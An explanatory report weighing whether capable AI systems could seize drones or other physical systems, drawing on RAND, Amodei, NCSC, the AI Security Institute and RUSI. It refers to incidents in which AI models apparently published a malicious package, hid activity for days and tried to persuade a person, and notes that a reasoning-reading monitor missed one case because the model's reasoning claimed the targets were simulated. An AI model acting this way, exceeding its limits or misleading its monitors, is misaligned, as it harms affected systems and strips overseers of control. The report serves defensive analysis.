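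In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that a large population of very capable AI systems could make up for having no bodies by taking control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars. None of the disclosed incidents involved a vehicle, so this step in his argument remains untested. Amodei also writes that he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail.

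A 2025 analysis by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that this would be very hard, though his team could not rule it out. An AI would need to have extinction as its goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and survive without people to maintain it.

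Causing extinction is much harder than seizing some drones, so the RAND conclusion does not show that seizure would be equally hard, but its list of conditions is still useful. The incidents provide some evidence on hiding, since the activity in the British test began on 25 July and the alert came on 28 July. The attempt to persuade a person failed. There is no evidence that an AI could maintain itself or a fleet of aircraft. An AI in control of a government might be able to order people to do the physical work and take as long as it liked, but it would already command the army, and this does not explain how it gained that control.

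Later evidence has weakened other sceptical forecasts. A 2025 Brookings article doubted the danger partly because language models seemed to have stopped improving quickly, which the Zero Energy results contradict. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a more careful forecast that year. It expected AI to increase the number and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors", according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. This fits Anthropic's first three cases, in which the models used basic techniques, better than OpenAI's, in which they exploited a previously unknown flaw. By December 2026 the centre was telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

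A third group expects defenders to gain as much from AI as attackers do. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* suggests using AI to strengthen systems, detect intruders and automate the response. In a two-week trial, the institute used AI models to search a test version of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real faults. Security proofs written by AI could eventually remove whole classes of flaws.

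The incidents show that this advantage is uneven. The public software registry automatically removed Claude's malicious package, but only after 15 systems had run it. Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of its first three cases and found that those designed to block actions as they happen would reliably have caught such behaviour. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the malicious software case because it concluded from that reasoning that the targets were simulated. Defenders who use AI to monitor another AI therefore have to check the monitored model's actions as well as its reasoning.

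Drones may also be harder to defend than the institute's cloud platform. An engineer can correct a cloud setting the same afternoon, but a repair to an armed drone has to pass tests and reach every aircraft, including those in storage. Until then, attackers need only one working flaw. However, the owners physically possess the drones and can ground a fleet while they look for the intruder.

According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage is likely to shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, insiders and operations that combine hacking with physical action. That would put a hostile AI without human helpers at a disadvantage, because it is weakest in those areas. An army would need to protect the technician with the portable drive and the crew that loads the missiles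 from deception as carefully as it protects the network.
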